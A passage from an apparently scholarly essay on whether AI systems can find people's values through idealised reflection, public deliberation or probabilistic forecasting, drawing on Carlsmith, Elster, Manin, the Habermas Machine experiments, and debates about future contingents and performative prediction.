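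| Option | Family score | Career score | Worth after family first | Worth after work first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the post | 2 | 9 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| Stay | 8 | 3 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Split the year | 6 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.75 |
| Sales job | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Ana's best option is to stay if she thinks about family first, and to take the post if she thinks about work first. Either way, she ranks the sales job last.

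More thinking would not necessarily help. If she goes back over the two subjects indefinitely, and each visit moves her a fifth of the way, her starting point matters less and less, but she never settles. Just after thinking about her parents she is at about 0.56 and ranks staying above going, but just after thinking about the laboratory she is at about 0.44 and her ranking is reversed. If each visit moves her much less than the one before, she does settle, but the result still depends on where she began. Her reflection has a single endpoint only if later thoughts move her enough to undo the effect of the first ones, but not so much that the latest thought always determines her ranking.

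These numbers are invented, and nobody can run ideal reflection to see how people would behave. The anchoring experiments show that the first price someone considers can still influence her after she has seen all the others. Something similar seems to happen in ordinary life, where what people come to care about often depends on whom they happened to meet or which books they read first. Such accidents could matter less to someone with unlimited time, but this is a hope about human psychology and does not follow from the definition of ideal reflection.

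### Who chooses the idealisation?

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that there is no neutral way to choose which way of reflecting is the correct one for Ana. If a machine's goal were written in a particular place in its program, one could make the machine more intelligent and check that the goal had stayed the same. People instead have a jumble of desires, habits and intuitions. Idealisation is supposed to turn this jumble into values, so there is no finished set of values to check the result against.

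Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. The prospect dismays her now, though after reading the novel she would say it had opened her eyes. The result of her ideal reflection depends heavily on whether it includes reading the novel, and she can know the effect in advance without knowing whether it would be insight or brainwashing.

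Full information seems the most neutral standard, since someone who had it would have nothing left to learn about the world, but a being that knew everything would be nothing like the person it started from. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and says that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. This being may have understood something precious, or it may have become an alien. Knowing everything also leaves the original difficulty in place, because if facts alone cannot determine how Ana should weigh her family against her work, having all of them will not settle the question.

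The standard could instead come from Ana's own views about how to reflect. This version is closest to the uncomputed product, because it supposes that she is already committed to a procedure for working out her values, which only has to run to the end. Carlsmith replies that most people have no explicit plan for this, and that any implicit one is a matter of interpretation. Ana would do something in every situation, but how she chose to reflect might depend on the weather or her breakfast. Treating one of these choices as her real procedure and the others as noise would be a substantial judgement. She might also be as torn about how to reflect as she is about the post. Telling her to use her preferred method would then be like telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to vote on the question using the best system.

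Asking which procedure an ideal Ana would choose is circular. Requiring only that Ana approve of the procedure after going through it is too weak, since anyone who could brainwash her into loving paperclips could probably also make her grateful for it.

Carlsmith concludes that even in ideal conditions, people sometimes have to create their values by choosing, much as Chang holds for options that are on a par. Carlsmith adds that even if every idealisation led to the same self, a person could still reject that self's authority. This second claim is stronger than necessary for the argument. If Ana would reject the verdict on hearing it, a thorough idealisation would have let her hear it and respond, so not every idealisation would have led to that verdict.

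### When the paths disagree

An assistant could act only on what all paths agree about. Yudkowsky suggests something close to this in reply to the problem of ordering, which is to consider every path together and look for coherence. Carlsmith expects a good deal of agreement, since hardly any plausible version of a person would end up devoted to eating bricks. Ana's assistant could then be uncertain about a real fact, namely whether she would reject the sales job on every path. It would have no fact to be uncertain about in the choice between the post and staying, where the paths disagree, so it would leave that decision to her. Someone still has to decide which paths count, because agreement would soon disappear if they included paths shaped by flattery or drugs. But excluding those paths is much less controversial than choosing between putting family first and putting work first.

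Another approach is to weight the paths. Muehlhauser and Williamson describe a parliament, based on an idea of Nick Bostrom's, in which simulated versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, vote and trade with one another. If we simply average Ana's paths with equal weights, the best option is to split the year, although neither version of her would put it first. Splitting the year remains best as long as the family-first path has between one third and seven ninths of the weight. Above that range she should stay, and below it she should take the post.

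The assistant can be uncertain about where the paths lead, but knowing where they lead would not determine how much weight each should get. Weighting each path by how likely Ana is to take it is not neutral, because the assistant's first question affects which path she takes. Muehlhauser and Williamson defend the parliament as a way for an AI to find out what is valuable to a person, not as a definition of it, so they do not require it to be perfect. That is reasonable if there is something to find out. But where the paths lead to different conclusions about the post, the parliament's vote would decide the question, and a different allocation of seats would decide it differently.

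If the assistant privileges one path, it has a single endpoint to find, and its task is most like calculating a product. It might choose the order in which Ana would have reflected without its help, although that order isn't wise just because nobody interfered with it. A reader of Carlsmith's essay proposed small steps instead, with Ana approving each one from the step before. This seems safer than one leap to a distant self, but Ord raised a problem with it in 2008. Today's Ana might approve of becoming a second Ana, who would approve of becoming a third, whom today's Ana would reject. Yudkowsky was willing to call that progress, since the ancient Greeks might be horrified by parts of modern civilisation. Ana might call it losing her way, and the series of steps doesn't settle which of them is right.

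Ideal reflection also needs a starting date. If it starts from Ana as she was before she spoke to the assistant, nothing the assistant says can change the result, but the result leaves out anything she has since learned to care about. If it starts from Ana as she is on the day she decides, their conversations are part of the input, so the assistant can influence its own target.

Even where ideal reflection fixes the target, that target gives the assistant less reason to listen to Ana. As in the off-switch game, deferring to her helps only if her answers are right often enough. If "right" means agreeing with her idealised self, an assistant that trusted its own model of that self could use it to overrule her. Yudkowsky warns people against doing this to one another, because they predict badly and are too ready to interfere in other people's lives for those people's own good. The essay does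 not apply this rule to superintelligent machines, but it would be sensible for Ana's assistant, which cannot reliably simulate years of her careful thought.

Where the admissible paths from a given starting point converge, ideal reflection therefore gives a machine a target that the machine does not create. This could matter a great deal for a very powerful machine, because the paths probably converge on rejecting the catastrophes that almost any version of humanity would reject. It helps Ana much less. She hardly needs an assistant to tell her to refuse the sales job, and her harder choice is difficult partly because small differences in how she thinks about it can change the answer. For that choice, the assistant would need a further decision about which reflection to trust, which no amount of computation could make for her. Yudkowsky allowed for this in 2004, writing that people will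 have to answer the hard way, "by making the decision", if no grand unifying theory is waiting to be found.

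## Values formed by public deliberation

Ana has to make up her own mind, but many choices that AI systems could help with belong to groups. Suppose a town has closed its high street to cars for a year and must now decide whether to keep it closed. Some residents have strong views and others have hardly thought about it. The council has an AI system that can read every comment it receives. The town may already have a preference for the system to find, or the residents may still have to work out together what they want.

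*The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986) describes the first possibility through social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual rankings into a group ranking. The theory assumes that each resident already ranks the options and that politics will not change those rankings, so the task is to combine them fairly. An assistance game could model the town in the same way, with one θ per resident, all drawn before anyone speaks.

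Elster thinks this treats voters too much like shoppers. A shopper's choice mainly affects her, while a vote about the high street affects everyone who uses the street. People also adjust their wishes to what they think they can have, like the fox who decides the grapes are sour. Residents who have lived with traffic all their lives may never have wanted a quiet street because they never expected one.

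The alternative is to change preferences through public argument before anyone counts them. Elster takes this idea from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas and deliberately simplifies it. A shopkeeper who wants the cars back because drivers buy from her can hardly give that reason at a public meeting. She has to say how cars help the town, and if she says it for long enough, she may come to care about that too. In the simplified theory, free and rational discussion would eventually lead everyone to want the same thing, so nobody would need to vote.

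Elster is sympathetic but raises several doubts. Discussion takes time, so most meetings will still end in a vote. People may agree only because they see what the majority favors, and Elster would trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it. The shopkeeper may also come to sincerely believe whichever theory of retail suits her shop.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein drew a similar contrast in *Preferences and Politics* (1991), arguing that governments cannot simply defer to existing preferences, because existing laws and options helped to produce them. The year without cars has presumably changed what some residents like, so surveys from before and after the trial could give different answers, and neither is a neutral record of what the town wants. Landwehr criticizes both traditions in *Rational Choice, Deliberative Democracy, And Preference Transformation*. Theories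 that take preferences as given neglect how people form them, and deliberative theories tend to treat preferences as if they were beliefs, which overlooks stable interests. A courier who loses twenty minutes a day to the closure may accept every argument for it and still want the road open.

### A will that forms during the discussion

The French political theorist Bernard Manin stated the idea most clearly in an essay published in English in 1987. He held that a decision is legitimate because of how people's wills form, not because it matches wills they already had. Saward (2000), in *Less than meets the eye*, quotes him as saying that the source of legitimacy is the process by which the will forms, "that is, deliberation itself". On this view, residents may arrive with wishes and half-formed opinions about the high street, but its value to them is still open, and they do not yet have a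 settled will for a council or a machine to discover.

Manin did not think that discussion would merge these wills into one. Niesen (2025) explains in a *Book Review* of Manin's collected essays that each person still has to be convinced individually, and that Manin expected no common or optimal result. Manin later preferred a model from ancient Athens, in which speakers attack each other's proposals while an audience listens, weighs the arguments and votes. Under this model, a resident who sat through the debate without speaking would still have deliberated. Manin first thought that majority rule followed from deliberation, since the approval of the greater number reflects the greater strength of one set of arguments. He later held that the right way to end a discussion depends on its purpose.

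In 1989 the American philosopher Joshua Cohen proposed a different test, under which an outcome is legitimate if and only if it "could be the object of free and reasoned agreement among equals". Because the test depends on what people could agree to, Saward objects that the discussion behind it is purely hypothetical and that one clever person could carry it out alone. Saward, who would rather base legitimacy on people's actual votes, sees this as a weakness in the theory, but it would make the test much easier for a machine to apply.

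### Predicting a discussion or holding it

Suppose the council's system correctly predicts that an ideal discussion would end in agreement to keep the cars out. The council can act on this prediction without holding the discussion if legitimacy depends on what an ideal discussion would conclude. But if legitimacy depends on people actually having the discussion, even an accurate prediction gives the council no authority, just as a pollster who predicts elections correctly has no authority to appoint the mayor. The council could reasonably use the prediction to prepare, for example by getting quotes for benches, but the residents would still have to decide.

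One of Manin's formulations seems to blur this line. On Niesen's account of the 1987 essay, deliberation produces what voters would have liked to say and do had they known the opposing evidence earlier. Manin's voters reach this judgement themselves after hearing the evidence, and their votes then link the discussion to the decision, even if the judgement sounds like something a machine could work out. McBride makes a related point in *Democratic ownership and deliberative participation*, that taking part matters because people own a democratic decision only if they can think of themselves as sharing in a collective act.

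The two accounts also differ on what to do when a real discussion goes badly. Suppose a few loud traders dominate the meeting and the town votes 55 to 45 to let the cars back in. If the ideal result is what counts, the town has made a mistake and the council has grounds to overrule it. If the process counts, the bad meeting makes the vote less legitimate, but the remedy is a better meeting and another vote. Saward asks how far a discussion can fall short of the ideal before its result stops being legitimate, and doubts that anyone could measure this. This is a serious difficulty for the process account, because every real meeting falls short in some way.

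The best argument for prediction is that it could give some weight to the views of people who cannot attend meetings. Elster warns that if politics demands a lot of participation, those who take part will come disproportionately from privileged groups. A nurse who works nights, for example, may miss every meeting. This is a good reason to present a forecast of her views at the meeting as evidence of who is missing, but a weaker reason to count the forecast as her vote, because if she has never thought about the high street, the model would be supplying an opinion she does not yet have.

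Cohen's test can also permit more than one outcome, so it gives a predictor limited guidance. Free and equal residents could agree to close the street all day or to open it for deliveries before ten, and the test provides no basis for choosing between these. The result might depend on which argument came first, as it might with one person's idealised reflection. A correct prediction would also not stay correct for ever. Mansbridge, a political scientist at Harvard, quotes Cristina Lafont's view that democratic control means responding to considered public opinion "as it forms and evolves over time", rather than at one moment.

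### How much discussion changes people's minds

The dispute would matter little in practice if discussion rarely changed people's views, because a survey would then give the same answer as deliberation. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, has tested whether discussion changes views since the 1990s with deliberative polls. The organisers survey a representative sample of people, give them balanced briefing papers, bring them together for moderated small-group discussions and sessions with experts, and then survey them again, without requiring them to reach agreement.

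Deliberation can change people's answers a lot. Electricity companies in Texas held eight deliberative polls of their customers between 1996 and 1998, and the average share willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing national issues at an event called America in One Room. Support among the Republicans for requiring undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to return fell from about 80 per cent to about 40. These results show that people's first answers are a poor guide to the answers they give after thinking. It is unclear from the figures how much of the change came from talking and how much from the briefing papers, whose writers had to choose what to include.

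Other discussions push people apart. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie gathered about sixty people in Colorado to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. People from liberal Boulder and people from conservative Colorado Springs met separately. Afterwards the liberals were generally more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in anonymous answers, and people within each group disagreed less. Psychologists call this group polarisation. Fishkin and his colleagues have found no strong tendency towards it in their polls, perhaps because moderators run the discussions and the briefing papers present more than one side.

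Suppose, using invented numbers, that people who live near the high street rate the closure 7 out of 10 on average, and an equal number who drive in from the villages rate it 3. If the two groups meet separately and polarise, their averages might move to 8 and 2. The overall average stays at 5, but the gap grows from four points to six. If they meet at mixed tables, they might end at 6 and 5, and the town as a whole would lean slightly towards the closure. A system that predicts what the town would conclude therefore has to assume how people are grouped. An ideal discussion would presumably use mixed tables, but that leaves open who should write the briefing papers and whether villagers who only shop in the town should have a vote.

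### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, put a language model in the mediator's chair. Their system, which they named the Habermas Machine, used two versions of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model that was already old at the time. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A round on one question took about 15 minutes:

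1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. One model drafted many possible group statements. The other predicted how each person would rank them, and the system combined the predicted rankings as in an election.
3. The participants ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
4. The system produced revised statements, and the participants ranked those too.

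The system therefore contains a prediction of how people would vote, but the prediction only selects drafts for them to judge.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers had one member of each of 75 groups act as mediator and offered them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. These mediators had some training but were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. In the main experiments, participants preferred the revised statements to the first versions about two-thirds of the time. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 36 per cent in the revised statements.

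The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to about one person changing sides in every five discussions. In the first of the three main cohorts, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

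Something about drafting and criticising the group statements helped to produce agreement, rather than just revealing a view that these people already shared. When another 372 participants read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, their agreement did not change. The effect may not be specific to AI, because views converged in a similar way in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

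The experiment could not show whether a different statement would have moved the same group's opinions in a different direction. The system drafted many candidates, and several of them might have won broad support. To find out, the researchers could have given similar groups different but equally popular statements and checked whether their opinions diverged. They surveyed people's positions right after the session, so the experiment also didn't show how long the changes lasted. When Strandberg and colleagues shifted people's political opinions with altered survey answers, more than half of the effect disappeared within a week.

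Some evidence suggests that the groups' opinions did not shift at random. In a virtual citizens' assembly, 200 people chosen to represent the British population discussed the same nine questions in separate groups. On five of the questions, opinions tended to move in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not move. This pattern is what one would expect if discussion led people towards conclusions that their own reasons supported, or if the same slant in the machine affected every group. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the statements' leanings and the way opinions moved, but their estimate was not precise enough to exclude a modest one.

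Critics have objected to the goal as well as the evidence. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several objections, including Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with the freedom that makes deliberation worthwhile. Volpe also reads Habermas as never having made consensus the aim of discussion, contrary to the simplified version that Elster discussed. Palomo Hernández adds that the choices of training data, target and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for.

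*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer. It defines "common ground" as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. A group statement might say that the residents agree about children's safety and disagree about deliveries. Tessler and colleagues want people to treat the machine's statements as proposals that they can change or reject. This fits Manin's account well if people feel free to reject them. But the 2024 system selected statements by how highly it predicted people would rank them, so it would choose a statement that sharpened a disagreement only if it predicted that people would like it. Tessler and colleagues also say that nobody knows whether participants would argue in good faith if real political decisions depended on the result.

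People may not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They were judging the idea without having seen a system's work. Their reluctance would be only a technical problem if a correct prediction were enough. If legitimacy depends on participation, it would count against using the system, because a discussion cannot form the wills of people who avoid it.

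### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to collect people's values directly instead of their opinions about policy. They recruited 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and politics, and asked each how a chatbot should respond to one of three difficult requests. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what they pay attention to in such choices, and summarised the answer on a "values card". Someone who began with the slogan "Abortion is murder" might end with a card about helping the girl find people with more life experience to talk to.

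Klingefjord and colleagues then connected the cards. GPT-4 wrote short stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's early search results, which gives a value more weight if it improves on other values that rank highly. Counting supporters gave a different result in the abortion case, where a value from a woman with relevant experience rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes.

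About 89 per cent of participants thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest, and many said they left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. The second result could mean that the interview uncovered a hidden value or helped to form a new one. Klingefjord and colleagues are not trying to record existing values in any case. They reject averaging because people's values improve as they learn, and an average would stop that learning.

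The arrows are harder to trust. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that the method is susceptible to bias in the model. For the high street, one card might be about children crossing without holding anyone's hand, and another about older people reaching the chemist. A good writer could tell a convincing story of someone growing from the first concern to the second, and an equally convincing one in the opposite direction. If participants approved both stories, the arrows would reflect the storytelling, whereas approval of only one would be much better evidence that they had recognised an improvement. The agreement the researchers report does not settle which of these happened unless participants also read the reverse stories.

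### Agents that deliberate for absent people

More recent systems do without discussion between people. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has an AI agent that interviews them, keeps a written record of their views and takes part in deliberations while they are away. The agents write opinions, propose shared statements and rank one another's proposals, and the site selects a winner. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points out the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations among 159 agents.

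Low and colleagues measured how similar the agents' opinions were to others in the same deliberation, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from memory scored 0.745 on average, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview with the user on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions written from memory reflected the language model's own default view, although only 33 opinions came from interviews, and users who agree to an interview may be unusual.

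Similar opinions make agreement easier to reach, so a consensus among such agents could come partly from the model they share. This is a problem even for those who think a good prediction would be enough. Better interviews might solve it. Low and colleagues cite earlier work with a precise standard: an agent represents someone faithfully if the group reaches the same outcome it would have reached with that person present. Researchers could test whether agents meet this standard by having the same people deliberate both in person and through their agents.

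An agent that passed the test would satisfy someone who cares only about the result. Manin's objection would remain, because the town would have a decision about its high street that no resident had thought through. The right to correct an agent helps, since a resident who dislikes the outcome can change what her agent said and have the site recalculate the result. But she has to think about the high street herself to know what to change.

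## Whether probabilities apply to what is not yet settled

A forecast of what a town would decide after a discussion gives a probability to a decision nobody has made. Ana's assistant does something similar if it has a credence of 0.6 that she will come to value living abroad. She has not moved yet, and perhaps nothing about her or the world today settles how she will feel once she has. A critic might object that a credence has to be in something true or false, and that the claim about Ana's future values is not yet either. The same objection would apply to any prediction of an unsettled event, and philosophers have argued about such predictions since Aristotle.

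### Aristotle's sea battle

Aristotle asked whether it can be true today that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. If it is true, the admirals seem unable to prevent the battle, and if it is false, they seem unable to start one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* calls the chapter where he raises this question the most influential text on how time, truth and possibility are related. A future contingent is a claim about an event that the past, the present and the laws of nature leave open.

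MacFarlane, in *Why Future Contingents Are Not All False*, compares the main views. On one of them, either "there will be a battle" or "there will be no battle" is already true, and tomorrow's events show which. It would then already be true or false that Ana will value living abroad, and the assistant would not know which.

The logician Richmond Thomason suggested in 1970 that neither "There will be a battle tomorrow" nor "There will not be a battle tomorrow" is true yet. Under his method, called supervaluation, a prediction is true if it holds in every way history could continue from now, false if it fails in all of them, and otherwise neither. "There will be a battle or there will not" holds in all of them, so it is true today although neither half of it is. MacFarlane, in *Future Contingents and Relative Truth*, adds that a prediction's truth depends on when someone assesses it. Today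 the prediction that there will be a battle is neither true nor false, but if the battle happens, people tomorrow can correctly say that the prediction was true.

Todd (2021), in *The Open Future*, argues that "there will be a battle" and "there will be no battle" are both false while both outcomes remain possible. Todd takes the first to mean that every future still possible contains a battle, and the second to mean that none does. This keeps the ordinary rules of logic, but it means that someone who predicted the battle was wrong even if it then took place.

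### Confidence in what is not true yet

If it is neither true nor false that Ana will value living abroad, a credence of 0.6 that she will is hard to defend, as Williams (2008) explains in *Aristotelian indeterminacy and the open future*. A credence can be judged by its distance from 1 if the claim is true and from 0 if it is not. Neither "Ana will value living abroad" nor "Ana will not value living abroad" is true, so the best credence in each is 0. Yet it is true that she either will or won't, so the assistant should apparently be certain that one of the two will happen while giving no credence to either. On Todd's view the zeros follow more directly, because both claims are false and nobody should have any confidence in a claim they know to be false.

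Williams concludes that we should keep the credences and give up the truth-value gaps. One reason is that people will pay far less for a bet that a fair coin will land heads ten times in a row than for a bet that it will land tails at least once. Credences of 1/1,024 and 1,023/1,024 explain this difference, whereas two credences of 0 would make both bets worthless.

Another reason comes from the philosopher David Lewis's principle that someone who knows the chance of an event should normally have a credence equal to it. A coin in mid-air already has a chance of one half of landing heads, even if it is not yet true that it will. If Ana's future tastes have chances too, the assistant's credence of 0.6 can be right or wrong today, because it estimates a chance that already exists.

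A credence can reflect ignorance as well as chance. MacFarlane points out that someone who thinks the laws of physics have already settled how a coin will land can still sensibly have a credence of 0.5 in heads. The assistant's 0.6 might likewise reflect both what it doesn't know about Ana and what is not yet settled about her. Suppose it thinks her chance of coming to value life abroad is either 0.9 or 0.3, depending on how easily she makes friends, and considers these equally likely. Its credence is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. If it learned everything there is to know about her today, its credence would move to 0.9 or 0.3, and it would reach 1 or 0 only later, once it was settled whether she came to value life abroad.

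Some of the difficulty seems to come from the word "will". In *Will done Better*, Cariani and Santorio (2017) imagine Cynthia, who comes to work in a Warriors cap, a Giants cap or no cap, at random with equal chances. A credence of 1/3 that she will wear the Warriors cap tomorrow seems right. If "will" meant "in every possible future", the credence would have to be 0, because she might wear the Giants cap. Someone can also win a bet that it will rain without winning a bet that rain is inevitable. Cariani and Santorio propose that "will" picks out the one future that comes about, although it may be indeterminate which future that is. The prediction then covers exactly the futures in which Cynthia wears the Warriors cap, which have a total probability of 1/3. Their account of "will" therefore allows a credence of 1/3, but they assume that probabilities over open futures make sense and do not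 explain what those probabilities measure.

MacFarlane thinks people can accept truth-value gaps and still have credences about the future. Someone who holds that the prediction of a battle tomorrow is not yet true does not have to accept that there will be no battle, so they need not rule one out. Todd, in *Précis of The Open Future*, finds this no better than being fairly confident that the King of France is bald while believing that France has no king. But Todd calls the credence problem terrible and admits to having no solution. Todd also accepts that it makes no sense to wonder today whether there will be a battle tomorrow.

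Denying that probabilities apply to unsettled events would also undermine ordinary forecasting. A meteorologist can put the probability of rain at 60 per cent on a hundred different days, and anyone can check whether it rained on about sixty of them. Insurers set premiums for accidents that have not happened. Neither needs to know whether the future is open, and insurers could continue even if physicists established that it was. A critic who calls uncertainty about unformed values incoherent therefore needs an argument that does not also rule out weather forecasts. The assistant's developers could check its credences in the same way, by asking a thousand users, a year after they moved abroad, whether they valued living there.

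This is a good defence of credences about what Ana will come to value, but not of the credence in an assistance game. That credence is about a fixed θ, and her answer next year directly tests only what she values by then.

### When waiting would not help

Waiting will settle whether there is a sea battle tomorrow, but some questions stay unsettled however long people wait. If a man's hair has thinned until he is neither clearly bald nor clearly not, looking at him again next week, when he has the same number of hairs, will not settle whether he is bald.

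Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, asks how someone should act in such a case, using an example from Peter van Inwagen. Alpha is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet. A person named Omega will come out, so altered that there is no fact about whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha cares only about what happens to Alpha, and can give up a last party to make an investment that would make Omega rich. Investing is worth +100 if Alpha is Omega and −100 if not, while refusing is worth +10 if Alpha is Omega and −90 if not.

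If the Cabinet gave Alpha an even chance of surviving, investing would be worth 0 on average and refusing −40, so Alpha should invest. In the actual case, Alpha has no chances by which to weigh the two possibilities, and nothing that happens later will reveal which was right. Williams therefore represents Alpha's state of mind with a set of credences, one for each acceptable way of settling the question. A rule called Caprice permits any act that is best under at least one of these ways, so Alpha may either invest or refuse. Under a further rule, Randomize, Alpha chooses at random, and the chance of each act equals the share of acceptable ways under which it is best. These shares don't measure how likely Alpha is to survive.

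In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams applies the same approach to people whose values conflict, and argues that it accounts for the features of hard choices that Chang describes. Suppose Ana's weight for family is between 0.4 and 0.6, and no fact about her narrows it further. On the earlier scores, taking the post is best for weights below about 0.47, splitting the year is best from there to about 0.56, and staying is best above that. Caprice permits any of these three and excludes the sales job. If every weight in the range counts equally, Randomize gives the post a chance of 1/3, splitting the year 4/9 and staying 2/9.

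If an assistant mistook these fractions for credences about Ana's real ranking, it would be treating a gap in her values as a gap in its knowledge, and would expect evidence that could never arrive. Nor does the assistant need to run the lottery for her. Williams's rules are for someone who has to act, and on one reading that person settles the question by acting, even if they choose arbitrarily. Ana can make up her mind this way, but if the assistant drew lots for her, her weights would still be just as unsettled.

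Developers can tell the two situations apart by asking what observation would count against a credence. If the claim is that Ana will say next June that she is glad she moved, they can ask her then. But there may be nothing to observe if the claim is that her career outweighs her family by some exact amount.

### A probability for each policy

Even when next year's observation will settle the matter, the probability of each result may depend on what the assistant does in the meantime. In the best-known form of decision theory, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), a decision-maker has credences over possible states of the world, and each act has a consequence in each state. Her credences are the same whichever act she is considering. This works for deciding whether to take an umbrella, because taking one doesn't affect whether it rains.

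Comparing acts state by state goes wrong when the acts affect which state occurs. Suppose that accepting the post is worth +10 to Ana if she settles abroad and −8 if she doesn't. Taking language lessons beforehand would lower either value by 1 but raise her probability of settling from 0.5 to 0.8. The state-by-state comparison favors skipping the lessons, because she is better off by 1 without them whether or not she settles. But accepting the post is worth 1 on average without the lessons, as in the earlier example, and 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 8 − 1 = 5.4 with them.

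The philosopher Richard Jeffrey solved this in 1965 by using the probability of each state given the act, which can differ from act to act. Causal decision theorists object that an act may be a sign of a state without helping to bring it about. For example, suppose the assistant tends to ask about a user's parents when the user has already mentioned missing them. Users who get that question would then put home first more often, even if the question had no effect on them. A causal decision theorist would count only the difference that asking makes. The two theories agree when the assistant has already taken into account everything that prompts its question.

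On both theories, the assistant has a probability for each policy, or way it might act. In the earlier example, the probability that Ana puts home first is 0.7 if the assistant asks about her parents and 0.3 if it asks about the laboratory. These probabilities are coherent, but they don't give the assistant a single prior.

A defender of Savage could look for states that the assistant doesn't affect. Perhaps Ana already has a fixed disposition to respond to each question in a certain way, and the assistant is uncertain which disposition she has. It could then have a single prior over her possible dispositions. The table shows two such priors, both of which fit the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

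| Ana's disposition | One possible prior | Another possible prior |
|---|---|---|
| Puts home first whichever question she hears | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Puts her career first whichever question she hears | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Puts home first only if asked about her parents | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Puts home first only if asked about the laboratory | 0 | 0.09 |

This is a legitimate way to restore a fixed unknown, but it has two weaknesses. Ana can hear only one question first, so no observation of her first answer could show which prior was better. She may also have no such disposition. Todd discusses Curley, who acts freely and was never offered a bribe, and denies that there is any fact about whether he would have taken one. If Todd is right, there may be no fact about how Ana would have answered the question she never heard.

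The more important limitation is that a disposition to be swayed is not a preference. If Ana puts home first only when someone asks about her parents, the assistant could predict this with certainty and still have no basis for choosing which priority to serve. Depending on how its designers define its objective, it might also have a reason to ask whichever question draws the answer that best serves that objective.

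### Predicting one's own choice

The assistant could get a single probability by also predicting its own behaviour. If it thinks there is a 0.9 probability that it will ask about Ana's parents, its overall credence that she will put home first is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

Isaac Levi, a philosopher who also worked on sets of credences like those Williams uses, thought decision-makers cannot do this. He argued that deliberating about what to do crowds out predicting what one will do. Bets illustrate the worry. The odds at which someone will bet on rain are a fair guide to how confident she is that it will rain. But if she is offered a bet that she will raise her arm, she can win by raising it, so her willingness to bet measures what she would do for the money. Her prediction also doesn't help her decide, since the value of raising her arm does not depend on how likely she is to do it.

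Levi's conclusion is controversial, and Hieronymi's example of the woman considering adoption counts against it. An engineer can predict the assistant by counting how often it asks each question.

The figure of 0.66 is a poor prior, even if the assistant can assign that probability. It depends on the assistant's habits as well as on Ana, so it would fall to 0.34 if the engineer reversed those habits, even if Ana stayed the same. If the assistant used 0.66 to estimate what Ana cares about, it would be treating its own habits as evidence about her.

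### Forecasts that make themselves accurate

Telling Ana a forecast may change the probability it reports. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is about. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of the property website Zillow, whose price estimates affect what houses sell for. A forecast that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing, so a recent review, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), goes too far in calling predictions performative whenever they concern people.

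Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two senses in which a performative prediction might be good. Let R(*f*, *g*) be the average error of prediction *g* when people have responded to prediction *f*.

- A prediction *f* is **stable** if R(*f*, *f*) is no greater than R(*f*, *g*) for any *g*. Given the outcomes that *f* produces, no other prediction would have fitted them better.
- A prediction *f* is **optimal** if R(*f*, *f*) is no greater than R(*g*, *g*) for any *g*. No other prediction would have had a smaller error on the outcomes it produced itself.

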